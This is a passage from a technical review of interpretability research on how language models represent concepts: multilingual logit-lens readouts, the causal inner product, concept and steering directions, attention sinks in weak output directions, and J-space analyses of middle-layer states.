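For the models with added training, the shares cover only that added stage. Zhong and colleagues used 166 words, each with translations in the other languages, and gave every model cloze tasks in its own language. Llama-2 decoded to English in its middle layers, as before. The models with added training decoded to a mixture, usually with English ahead. The balanced models mostly decoded to their own language from an early stage and gave English little probability. Lucie was a partial exception. English sometimes scored higher in that model, probably because some of the English words also exist in French.

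The readout doesn't depend only on which language has the larger share of the training data. Jais saw twice as much English as Arabic, yet Zhong and colleagues include it among the models that mostly decode to their own language. The imbalance was larger in Swallow. According to an earlier version of the study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Swallow's added training came to 100 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2. Over both stages, it saw about 20 times as much English as Japanese, yet Japanese still appeared in its middle layers. A fairly small amount of later training can evidently change the readout.

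The language of the task also matters. In translation, the balanced models' middle layers first favoured the well-trained language closer to the source, then the one closer to the target, before the output language became dominant. When the models translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to a fragment of the English word, LLM-jp-3's to the Japanese 準備, and Swallow's to both.

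Two features of the measurement probably exaggerate the role of the specialized language. Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens, and they supply the correct earlier tokens at each step. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a one-token word scores 0.8 and a three-token word scores 0.51. Swallow has 43,176 tokens in its vocabulary, and Llama-2 has 32,000. If many of the additional tokens are Japanese, Japanese words need fewer tokens in Swallow and score higher even if nothing else changes.

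The other problem is overlap between Japanese and Chinese. The team chose words that are written differently in the two languages, but some still share a character. "Music" is 音楽 in Japanese and 音乐 in Chinese, so a state that strongly predicts 音 raises the scores of both. This could account for some of the Japanese in translations into Chinese, but not for the example of 準備, which shares no character with the Chinese word, 准备.

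Zhong and colleagues also asked 49 questions whose answers depend on the country. When they asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country", its middle layers decoded to "English", and its final answer was the Japanese word for English. A readout that favoured English tokens could not alone cause this error, because the wrong answer also appeared in the model's output. In this example, the bias affects the content of the answer, although one question is little evidence of how often that happens.

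### Newer models and the role of the last layers

More multilingual training hasn't removed the English readout in every model. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen-3-32B still leaned towards English through its middle layers. BLOOM-7.1B showed no such lean, but the lens is unreliable on that model.

Tamo and colleagues found that on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen answered in the intended language only 45% of the time, and 8% when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language. They then retrained only the last few layers of Qwen and BLOOM, which contain 3 to 5% of the parameters. Afterward, both models used the intended language more than 98% of the time without losing accuracy, almost matching the result of retraining the whole model.

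The earlier layers were frozen, so their states for a given prompt could not have changed. Middle-layer states that lean towards English in the logit lens can therefore support reliable output in another language.

Training alters both a model's states and its unembedding matrix, so comparing models doesn't by itself show which one changes the readout. Swallow could help separate the two because it began as a copy of Llama-2. One could decode each model's states with the other's final normalization and unembedding matrix, using only words whose tokens exist in both vocabularies. If Swallow's states still decoded to Japanese through Llama-2's matrix, the added training must have changed the states. If the decoded language changed with the matrix, the English result would depend mainly on the unembedding rows. The test would work only if the added training had left the two models' coordinates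 roughly aligned, which one could check with English prompts.

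## Whether concept directions follow the geometry of the output vocabulary

Low token energy may mean that a model represents concepts separately from its output vocabulary, but it may also result from how the output layer works. To change one feature of the next word and nothing else, a hidden state may have to move in a direction in which the output vectors have only small components. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives a formula for such directions from the unembedding matrix alone. The formula applies to the final layer, so it can't establish why token energy is low in the middle layers.

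### How a direction changes the odds

As with "flower" and 花, the log-odds between any two tokens *a* and *b* are the inner product of the final state *h*, after normalization and gain, with their unembedding contrast:

log [ P(*b*) / P(*a*) ] = *h* · (*u*_b − *u*_a)

Adding a vector *δ* to *h* therefore adds *δ* · (*u*_b − *u*_a) to the log-odds, whatever the value of *h*. In the toy vocabulary, the contrast between 花 and "flower" is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), so adding (0.5, 0) to the normalized state raises the log-odds of 花 over "flower" by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

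Softmax training ties concepts to output vectors because the loss depends on the final state only through the output probabilities. A model that has learned when to write "queen" instead of "king" must encode that choice in the component of its final state along the difference between the two words' output vectors. If the differences for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and "actor" and "actress" are parallel, changing one component can shift the relative probabilities within all three pairs.

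Park and colleagues define a concept as something about the output that can change in isolation, such as a person's gender or the language of a word. Its unembedding contrast γ is the direction shared by the contrasts of all its word pairs. The log-odds between the two words in any pair are then the inner product of the state with γ, multiplied by a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ is the direction for *measuring* a concept in a final state.

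The direction for *changing* a concept is a different vector, λ, which is not the eigenvalue λ from the token-energy formula. Adding λ to the state raises the odds of the concept without changing the odds of any "causally separable" concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-or-French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not.

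λ must have a positive inner product with its own concept's γ and an inner product of zero with the γ of every separable concept. It can meet both requirements without pointing along its own γ. The two directions would coincide if separable concepts had contrasts at right angles, but nothing in the training loss guarantees this. Multiplying every row of U by an invertible matrix and every final state by that matrix's inverse transpose can change the angles without changing any probabilities. Moving the learned gain from the states to the rows is a simple example. Token energy depends on ordinary angles, so it can change too.

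Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary inner product with one that does put separable concepts at right angles, the causal inner product. With Σ for the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary, their version of it is

⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *b*, which gives λ = Σ⁻¹γ

The inverse covariance shrinks γ along directions in which the rows vary a lot and stretches it along directions in which they vary little.

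### A direction with low token energy that controls the output

A two-dimensional example, which is not in the paper, shows how far apart λ and γ can be. Suppose the rows have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and no covariance between the axes, so Σ = diag(1, 0.01). Let the contrast for gender be γ = (1, 0.2). Then

λ = Σ⁻¹γ = (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20)

Suppose the language contrast is (1, −0.05). It is only 14 degrees from the gender contrast, but its inner product with λ is 1 − 1 = 0. Moving the state along λ therefore changes gender without changing language.

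We can get token energies by rescaling Σ so that its diagonal adds up to 1 and using it in place of the matrix C in the energy formula. This is a simplification, because C uses rows scaled to length 1 and doesn't subtract their average.

| Direction of a step of length 1 | Change in the log-odds for gender | Change in the log-odds for language | Token energy of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 1.02 | 0.97 | 99% |
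| λ | 0.25 | 0 | 11% |

A step along γ has a larger effect, but it changes the language almost as much as the gender. Both contrasts lie mostly along the first axis, so separating them requires moving mostly along the second, where the rows vary little. In this example, λ has a token energy of 11%, while a random direction would have about 71%. An account based on the output layer can therefore predict low token energy, so low token energy doesn't by itself show that a direction belongs to some other space.

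The causal inner product removes the difference between γ and λ. Multiplying γ by Σ^(−1/2) and λ by Σ^(1/2) gives (1, 2) in both cases. In these rescaled coordinates, the rows vary equally in all directions, so token energy is 100% for every direction and cannot distinguish one direction from another.

### How large the effect could be in Llama-2

The variances in the example differ by a factor of 100, but Llama-2's average variances differ much less. We can make a rough estimate from the spectrum that Wendler and colleagues published for the 70-billion-parameter model, using the three bands of principal components from the random-baseline calculation. The estimate assumes that the squared length of the concept's contrast is spread over the components in proportion to their variance, as it is on average for the contrast between two random rows. It also assumes that variances are equal within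 each band and that the rows share no common direction.

| Direction | Squared length in the strongest 25% | In the middle 29% | In the weakest 46% | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical contrast γ | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Random direction | 25% | 29% | 46% | 85% |
| λ = Σ⁻¹γ | 9% | 19% | 72% | 70% |

The values for the random direction and λ are upper limits, because unequal variances within a band would lower both. On these figures, the formula lowers token energy to about a fifth below the chance value. If a common direction lowers the chance value to 20%, λ would be about 16%.

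The measured 20% would fit this account easily if chance is near 20%, but much less easily if chance is near 85%. In that case, some directions would need far less variance than their band's average. If 1% of them had about 1/1,600 of the average variance, that would be enough, because the inverse covariance would then put most of λ on those directions. The published percentages don't rule this out.

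This all applies to directions that change a single concept. A whole state also contains everything else the model has stored at that position, and the formula doesn't determine the token energy of the rest.

### What the derivation assumes

Park and colleagues prove the relation between γ and λ under conditions that real models can satisfy only approximately:

- All word pairs for a concept have exactly parallel contrasts.
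- Some inner product puts every pair of separable concepts at right angles.
- There are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 model), and their contrasts span the space.
- For a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, with equal chances for all tokens, the inner products of its row with the λ vectors of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

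The requirement for thousands of separable concepts is the hardest to check, and Park and colleagues examine 27 concepts. Even if all four conditions hold, the inner product isn't unique. It contains one free positive number per dimension, and they set all of these numbers to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. This is less of a problem for token energy than it seems, because their equations imply that, for the concepts that span the space, other choices change only the length of Σ⁻¹γ relative to the correct λ, not its direction.

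Giving all tokens equal weight is more questionable, because a state with an entropy of one or two bits gives almost no probability to most of the vocabulary. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) later argued that no flat geometry is enough for softmax models, since the distance between two states should reflect how much their output probabilities differ. The paper also calls it a type mismatch to add a measuring direction to a hidden state, as is usually done. Its alternative is to average the unembedding rows, weighted by the current output probabilities, add the direction to that average, and then find the hidden state that produces the new average.

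Differentiating their formula shows that, for a very small step, their method reduces to λ = Σ⁻¹γ with each token weighted by its current probability. The fixed formula is therefore a kind of average over contexts, and it may be a poor approximation when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens.

### Tests on word vectors

In Llama-2-7B, the contrasts between paired words share a direction for most of the 27 concepts tested. Park and colleagues used between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept and compared each pair's contrast with the average of the others. The match was clearly closer than for random word pairs, except for the relation between a thing and its part. The directions of most separable concepts were nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product.

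These directions were also nearly at right angles under the ordinary inner product, which surprised Park and colleagues, who suggest that initialization or training may favour rows with roughly equal variance in all directions. This fits the modest effect estimated above, because λ and γ are similar when the variances are similar. The causal inner product still did better. Under the ordinary one, the contrast between frequent and infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, but it overlapped much less after rescaling. In Gemma-2B, only the causal version reflected the words' meanings.

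Near-orthogonality is a weak test because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about rescaling in high dimensions and instead examines the exceptions to orthogonality.

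Among the 28 contrasts between pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, most of those without a language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the remaining overlap followed known similarities between languages. This is better evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, though similar spelling could produce some of the overlap. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also supports rescaling the unembedding rows by their covariance. It trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break vectors down into a small number of reusable features, on these rows and found coherent features only after rescaling them.

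Park and colleagues tested λ itself by adding it to final states. They took 15 contexts that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of the male-to-female λ. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. For "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely token and "king" dropped out of the top five.

The result shows that the word vectors have the right structure, but not that the model uses it. No layer comes after the final state, so the change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with a contrast, and it has to be the same in all 15 contexts. The paper leaves to future work the separate question of how earlier layers bring a state from "king" to "queen".

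### Concept directions in 17 models

Acharya and colleagues computed directions for the same 27 concepts from hidden states rather than word vectors. They ran each word through a model on its own, took the difference between the final-layer states of each pair of words, and averaged the differences for each concept. They then measured how much of each direction's squared length lies along the strong and weak eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix of the unembedding rows.

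Their summary measure, the Gini deviation, compares the cumulative share of a direction's squared length with that of the rows' variance, from the strongest eigenvector to the weakest. It is zero when the two shares grow together and negative when the direction is weighted towards the weak eigenvectors, with a minimum of about −0.5. The table shows averages over models.

| Vectors | Mean Gini deviation |
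|---|---|
| Concept directions at the embedding layer | −0.01 |
| Concept directions after the first layer | −0.17 |
| Concept directions halfway through the model | −0.30 |
| Concept directions at the final layer | −0.28 |
| Random directions | about −0.20 |
| Unembedding contrasts for the same concepts (11 models) | +0.09 |

The figure for random directions follows from the mean gap of 0.082 that Acharya and colleagues report between concept directions and random ones of the same length. Zero is the wrong baseline because a random direction does not depend on the rows' variance, so it already has more of its length in the weak directions than the rows do. This effect alone accounts for about 70% of the final-layer value.

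The finding holds against this baseline in only 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions are Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. This matters for token energy, which Wendler and colleagues measured in two model families, Llama and Mistral. Llama-2 was not among the 17 models, and for its closest relatives in the sample, there is no good evidence that concept directions avoid the heavily used part of the space more than expected by chance.

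The baseline also weakens a check on the method. Subtracting the states of paired words cancels whatever they share, and the shared part may lie along the strong eigenvectors. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with linear probes, which involve no subtraction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions had a mean of −0.185, which is highly significant against zero but only 0.01 below the mean for random directions in the same model (−0.175).

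The unembedding contrasts tend to show the opposite pattern. Acharya and colleagues compared these contrasts with differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens in four models. The means were between −0.07 and −0.12 for the random pairs and between +0.05 and +0.10 for the concept pairs. Two words that differ in one concept therefore differ mainly along directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot.

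Acharya and colleagues call this a dual geometry and suggest that processing may rotate meaning into quiet directions, away from grammar. The formula λ = Σ⁻¹γ suggests a less surprising explanation, because it turns contrasts that lean towards the strong directions into state directions that lean towards the weak ones. For Llama-2-70B's published spectrum, the estimate in the previous table corresponds to a Gini deviation of about −0.30 for λ and −0.17 for a random direction. The observed averages are similar in size.

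The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies' directions mean different things. The λ for male-to-female makes "queen" more likely as the *next* word, while the state for the word "queen" on its own predicts what comes *after* it. A direct test would take prompts that lead up to "king" or "queen", subtract their final states, and check whether the difference has a higher cosine with Σ⁻¹γ or with γ.

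The layer profile doesn't closely match the stages of the English readout. Most of the shift happens in the first layer, long before a logit lens would decode a word. Between the middle and the end, there is a small move back towards the strong directions, from −0.295 to −0.277. This is consistent with the late rise in token energy, but it is too small to explain much.

### Steering along strong and weak directions

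To test whether the weak directions serve a purpose, Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into its components along the strongest tenth and the weakest tenth of the eigenvectors. They added each component separately at four layers in the second half of the model and measured the model's perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. Perplexity rises when a model predicts text less well, so a large increase means the addition disrupted the model.

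In Gemma-2-2B at a steering strength of 20, the strong component raised perplexity by 4.8% and the weak one by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 5, the increases were 383% and 223%. At high strengths both components often made the output useless, so Acharya and colleagues counted only the 13 of 30 settings in which neither increase exceeded 1,000%. The difference between the components was significant in seven of these, across four of the five models, and the strong component raised perplexity more in all seven. Mistral-7B showed no significant difference.

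They acknowledge that they chose the 1,000% limit after seeing the results and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. More importantly, the test only measures harm to ordinary text. To show that concepts are represented in the weak component, they would need to establish that it can still change the concept. The output layer alone would also lead us to expect more disruption from the strong directions, because moving along them changes many logits at once.

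### Whether the transport result counts against the formula

Acharya and colleagues originally wanted to use the causal inner product to carry concepts from one language to another. The standard method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto another's. They first rescaled each language's vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance computed from that language's tokens, and then checked whether the transported concept had a higher cosine similarity with the target language's own version.

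Rescaling with the real covariance matrices did not meaningfully improve on plain alignment. Over 17 models and four language pairs, it beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, with a mean gain in cosine of 0.0009. A control using fake covariance matrices, with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, beat plain alignment in 51.0% of cases, with a mean gain of 0.0010. The difference between real and fake was not significant (p = 0.95).

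This is fair evidence that the procedure doesn't help with transport, but it is weaker evidence against the causal inner product because of the rescaling used. In the theory, Σ^(−1/2) is the rescaling for unembedding vectors, and hidden-state vectors need the opposite one, Σ^(1/2). Acharya and colleagues apply Σ^(−1/2) to concept vectors that, by their description, come from hidden states. In the two-dimensional example, this turns λ into (1, 200) instead of (1, 2), which exaggerates the difference between the two spaces. Repeating the test with Σ^(1/2) would be easy.

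Rescaling may also have little to improve. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts from the average hidden states of stories in five languages, without rescaling. For the median concept, a direction built from four of the languages correctly ranked a random pair of stories in the fifth, one about the concept and one about its opposite, more than 99% of the time. Ordinary geometry is evidently good enough for that task, though classifying stories is less demanding than reproducing a direction exactly.

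The null result is evidence against the stronger idea that the eigenvectors of Σ are natural axes for whatever a model represents. Park and colleagues' result doesn't depend on that idea. It relates two directions for one concept at the output and doesn't cover how languages align with each other.

### Why the middle layers need a different matrix

The formula uses the rows of U because they connect the final state to the logits. A state at layer 50 of 80 also affects the logits through the 30 layers that follow. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) accounts for these layers with the Jacobian J, a matrix whose row for each token gives the effect of a small change in the middle-layer state on that token's final logit. Finding which changes in that state affect a concept requires mapping the concept's output vector back through J.

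At a middle layer, the rows of J have the same role as the rows of U at the final layer. If the later layers did nothing, which is the assumption behind the logit lens, J would equal U apart from the normalization. If they applied a fixed rotation, the rows of J would be rotated copies of the rows of U, and a concept could align perfectly with its effect on the output whatever its token energy. In a real model, J also changes from prompt to prompt, so no single covariance Σ can be used in λ = Σ⁻¹γ.

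Successful steering doesn't show that concept directions follow the geometry of the output vocabulary, because a vector that produces a concept is not necessarily the direction in which the model encodes it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits at the middle layers of two models and found that geometrically different vectors changed behaviour in the same way.

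*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) shows that a small part of a middle-layer direction can affect the text if it lies along particular output vectors. The paper's steering vector made Gemma and Llama models write analogies, but at high strengths the models repeated the word "Imagine" endlessly. Removing the unembedding directions of the problem tokens from the vector stopped the repetition and shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%. At normal strengths, the original and edited vectors worked about equally well.

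A vector that becomes 1 to 5% shorter loses 2 to 10% of its squared length. By the earlier arithmetic for Llama-2-70B, having about 1% of the squared length along one token's output vector is enough to give that token a probability of 90%, so the repetition is not surprising. However, the removal covered only a few tokens, and the rest of the vector could still lie along other tokens' output vectors.

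## What the part of a state outside the prediction does

If only a small part of a middle-layer state determines the next word, the model might use the rest to represent concepts. The rest might also hold signals unrelated to meaning. Llama-2 has at least one such signal, in the directions that affect the logits least. This signal lets attention heads contribute almost nothing when they have no useful information to copy.

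### Attention sinks in the weakest output directions

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, split the unembedding matrices of the three Llama-2 models into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. The weakest 5% are the "dark" directions, about 410 of the 8,192 in the largest model. Cancedda first suspected that models use them for features of the whole text, which could then persist over long distances without disturbing the prediction of the next word. This would have resembled the idea of a concept space separate from the vocabulary, but the experiments pointed to a more mundane use.

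Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head gives every available position a weight, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it puts most of its weight on the marker that opens every text, which is called an attention sink. This works only if the information copied from the marker barely affects the next-word prediction, and the dark directions are well suited to carrying such information.

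In the 13-billion-parameter model, the fourth layer's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) adds a very long vector to the marker's state, almost all of it in dark directions. The vector draws the heads' spare attention and stays until the last few layers erase it. When Cancedda removed the dark directions from this block's output, the model became much worse at predicting text.

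To test whether the dark directions do anything else, Cancedda swapped the weak components of states between different texts, at the same layer and position. The marker's state is the same in every text because nothing comes before it, so the swap leaves the sink intact but gives every other position a component from the wrong text. Swapping the dark 5% caused no sharp drop in performance, but removing it from the marker's state alone did. At ordinary positions, the darkest directions therefore seem to contain little that is both specific to the text and important for prediction.

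The directions just above them matter more. When Cancedda kept the dark 5% but removed the next-weakest 25% after layer 12, the average loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, raising perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5. The model still worked, but it had lost something useful, and the test doesn't show whether the lost information was conceptual. The texts were 405 English passages and some program code, and Cancedda warns that other scripts might give different results.

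The sink vector can't directly explain the low token energy that Wendler and colleagues found, because they measured states at the last position, not at the opening marker. Ordinary states also have dark components, but these are apparently too small to explain it either. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the dark part is on average less than 0.75 times as long as the rest, which corresponds to at most about 36% of the squared length, compared with 5% for a random direction. If the rest of the state were spread evenly over the other directions, even a dark share of 36% would lower token energy by only about a fifth, for example from 85% to 70%.

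Cancedda's decomposition also gives evidence about the unknown chance value of token energy. In all three models, the unembedding matrix has one large singular value (a measure of how strongly a direction affects the logits) and a long tail of smaller ones. The strongest direction closely tracks token frequency. A component shared by all the matrix's rows would produce this kind of spectrum, so the chance value is less likely to be as high as 85%. For it to be as low as 20%, the largest singular value would have to be about 22 times the root mean square of the others, by the same arithmetic as before, and the paper doesn't state that ratio.

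### Attention writes at right angles to the final logits

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) argues that keeping most of a state away from the output has its own purpose. The paper studies 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, trained on English web text. It passes the vector that each attention or feed-forward block adds to the state (its "write") through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, then measures the angle between the resulting 50,257 logits and the model's final logits.

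Attention writes were 75 to 96° from the final logits at every layer. Feed-forward writes were about 85° from them through most of the model and about 55° at the end. Oskin concludes that attention works in a subspace that the unembedding matrix discards.

The angle alone doesn't show this, because a write at 90° to the final logits can still change them. In the toy vocabulary, suppose the final logits are 3 for "flower", 2 for 花 and 1 for "stone", and that one write contributed −0.5, 2 and −2.5 to them. The two lists are at right angles, since −1.5 + 4 − 2.5 = 0, but without this write "flower" and "stone" would tie at 49% each. Oskin's own breakdown of the logits shows something similar on a larger scale, with individual writes promoting various other tokens and these contributions largely cancelling by the last layer.

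An intervention gives better evidence. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention heads copy, called values, towards the output and compared the increase in next-token loss with that from a random rotation of the same size. The increase was 64 times as large at 10°, with a range of 38 to 82 across five models, and 84 times as large at 20°. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of receiving a mixture from several positions, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14.

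Oskin's explanation is that attention would otherwise mix predictions from different positions. In "The capital of Germany is", the right prediction after "capital" is "of". A head that copied this prediction to the last position would push the model towards "of" when it should produce "Berlin". Values that point away from the output can move information between positions without this side effect.

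The ratios probably exaggerate the effect, because a random rotation of 10° may do very little harm. At 40°, where any rotation damages the model, the ratio is only 16. The control also has a weakness: a model without mixing across positions is already badly impaired, which could make the effects of the two rotations look similar. Oskin presents the purpose as an inference from the experiment, not as an independent result.

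Mixing also can't directly explain why feed-forward writes in layers 1 to 7 are about as far from the final logits as attention writes (84.5° and 84.9° on average), since feed-forward blocks don't mix positions. Oskin suggests that they use the same directions as attention because they read and add to the same content.

### Forcing every layer towards the output

If this separation were essential, a model trained without it should perform badly. Oskin tested this by adding a training penalty that pushed the state at every layer towards the final prediction. One version penalized differences between the probabilities decoded from each layer and the final probabilities. Another penalized only the angle between each layer's logits and the final logits.

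| Training | Angle halfway through the model | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Effective dimensions in the early and middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75° | 26.6% | 19.2 | 24 |
| Strongest penalty on probabilities | 15° | 14.2% | 28 | not given |
| Penalty on angles | about 13° | 25.8% | 19.5 | 14 |

The penalty on angles left performance almost unchanged, so at this scale a model can predict text well with its middle layers aligned to its output. But the states used fewer effective dimensions, and the effects of the feed-forward and attention blocks mostly cancelled. On average, the feed-forward blocks added 9,103 to the answer's logit while attention subtracted 8,113. In ordinary models, the feed-forward blocks added only 255. Separation therefore looks like an easier solution than alignment.

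In their last layers, the models Oskin measured mostly add the answer to the existing state. Over layers 8 to 11, the best-fitting rotation of the earlier state accounted for only 38% of the change, and the state became 1.74 times as long. This makes it more plausible that Llama-2's late rise in token energy comes from an added component rather than a rotation of the existing state.

Oskin also compared two models trained from different random starting points. After he aligned them by their output vectors, their directions for concepts were still about 90° apart at every layer, as unrelated directions would be. If the output vectors determined the concept directions, aligning the output vectors should have brought the concept directions closer together.

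All of these results come from a single author's small models. Only five of the nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model, and the averages exclude the other four. In each failed run, some writes were more than 100° from the final logits, which did not happen in any usable model.

### Splitting a state around the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, covers 18 much larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, but defines the output more narrowly. The study divides each state into four perpendicular parts:

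- P is the component along the unembedding row of the one token that the model finally predicts.
- D is the component of the remainder along the few directions in which states from different prompts vary most (at most 12 in the interventions).
- S is the component along the next few such directions (at most 16).
- F is everything else, which covers thousands of dimensions.

Guda calls P, D and S together the "prediction interface". On prompts with one-word answers, D has about 4 effective dimensions and S about 10.5 in the instruction-tuned models, and neither number grows with the width of the model. These counts don't measure how much of a state's length lies in D or S.

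Only P is defined using the vocabulary. The method chooses D and S by how much they vary between prompts, and both are at right angles to the predicted token's row by construction. They are called close to the prediction because of their place in the sequence, not their angle to any output vector. When Llama-2 translates a word into Chinese as 花, P would be the component along the row for 花. The row for "flower" would lie mostly outside P and could lie largely in F. A state could therefore have nearly all its length in F and still decode as "flower".

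Scrambling F once in an early layer, without changing its length, changed the next-token probabilities by an average of 2.8 nats (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Interventions on D or S changed them by at most 0.05 nats. Halving the length of F changed them by only 0.047 nats, so the direction of F matters far more than its length. But scrambling F disrupts thousands of dimensions at once, including most of what the states for all prompts have in common, so it can't show whether the important part is conceptual.

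Rotating smaller sets of directions at every step of text generation gives more detail. Guda did this about 70% of the way through the layers of each of ten models and compared the outputs with those of the unaltered models.

| Rotated directions | Outputs that differ from the first token | Average number of tokens before the first difference | Outputs that become a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
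| D | 64% | 1.2 | 42% |
| S | 28% | 5.6 | 9% |
| The 33 to 51 strongest directions in F | 23% | 6.5 | 6.5% |

After the rotation in F, most outputs stayed coherent and kept the same general form, but their content changed. At least some of F therefore influences what the model writes several tokens later. Other directions in F seem more involved in keeping the output coherent. When Guda rotated the directions along which F changes from one token to the next, 92% of the outputs broke down. F evidently contains both kinds of information, although the boundary between them is unclear.

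Part of F hardly changes during generation, and this part accounts for 30% to 82% of F's squared length, depending on the model. If Llama-2's states are similar, their token energy may mostly reflect a background component that has little to do with the concept in the prompt.

The study doesn't establish that the predicted token is special. Guda notes that dividing states using the second most likely token, or a random direction, might have shown the same order. I think this is likely because removing one direction out of thousands usually has little effect on the remaining principal components. The predicted token's row was on average 84 to 87° from the main directions of variation, but this is weak evidence because angles this close to 90° are common in such large spaces.

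### A small component linked to words the model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the part of a state that can influence later words as well as the next one. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in a middle-layer state affects the final states at the same position and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. With J for this average effect, the lens is

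softmax( U · norm( J*h* ) )

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. Each row of UJ is a direction that makes the model more likely to produce one token, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as all nonnegative combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of the states. To see how much of a concept it contains, Gurnee and colleagues took the state just before the model answers "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. With 16 directions, the J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of these concept vectors. Some of that could arise by chance, since the best 16 of 32,000 random directions would account for about 2.5% of a random vector in a space the size of Llama-2-70B's.

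The small component had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". Gurnee and colleagues swapped the chosen item's internal vector with another item's, scaled every change to the same size, and counted how often the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

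| What they exchanged | New item among the top five |
|---|---|
| Single rows of UJ | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

The last figure fell to zero when they also stopped the rest of the vector from influencing the J-space in later layers. So about 93% of a concept vector can lie outside the J-space and have little effect on which word the model reports. This is partly because the method selects directions for their effect on the output. The part outside the J-space may still encode details of the concept that a one-word answer doesn't test.

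The model also uses information outside the J-space. When an adjective should come next in a passage, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only if the model was asked for the part of speech. The model was using grammatical information without representing the word "adjective" in the J-space. With the J-space suppressed, it could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning.

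A middle-layer concept in the J-space can be closely linked to a word through the later layers even when the model isn't about to write that word. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. Its output switched to the next piece of the copied sentence only in the final layers.

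The plain logit lens captured much of the same content, though less reliably in early layers. The tuned lens tended to show the final output early, which supports Wendler and colleagues' decision not to use it.

### Three meanings of "off the output"

Guda measures whether a vector is at right angles to the row of one predicted token, and Oskin measures whether its logits are at right angles to the final logits. Each is a single condition on the vector, so in Llama-2-70B it would leave 8,191 of the 8,192 dimensions available, including nearly all the directions in which other tokens' rows lie. By contrast, token energy is low only when a vector is poorly aligned with the vocabulary as a whole.

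Adding a third coordinate to the toy vocabulary, with a zero there in every row, shows how much these properties can differ. The final logits are again 3 for "flower", 2 for 花 and 1 for "stone". The vector (9, −7, 0) points in the same direction as the write in the earlier example.

| Vector | Angle to the row for "flower" | Angle between its logits and the final logits | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
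| (2, −1, 0) | 90° | 79° | 95% |
| (9, −7, 0) | 101° | 90° | 89% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 90° | undefined, because all its logits are zero | 0% |

The first two vectors are more aligned with the vocabulary than a random direction in this space, which has a token energy of 77%. Only the third vector has low token energy.

None of these studies replicates the Llama-2 measurement, because none calculates token energy. Cancedda comes closest, using the same models and output matrix. A state entirely in the dark directions would have low token energy. But a state spread over many moderately weak directions can also have a token energy of 20%, with very little of the state in the darkest 5% of directions.

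The J-space share differs from token energy because it uses the rows of UJ and allows only a few of them at a time. Calculating token energy once with the rows of U and once with the rows of UJ, each against its own random baseline, would show how much of Llama-2's low token energy comes from comparing middle-layer states with vectors meant for the final layer.
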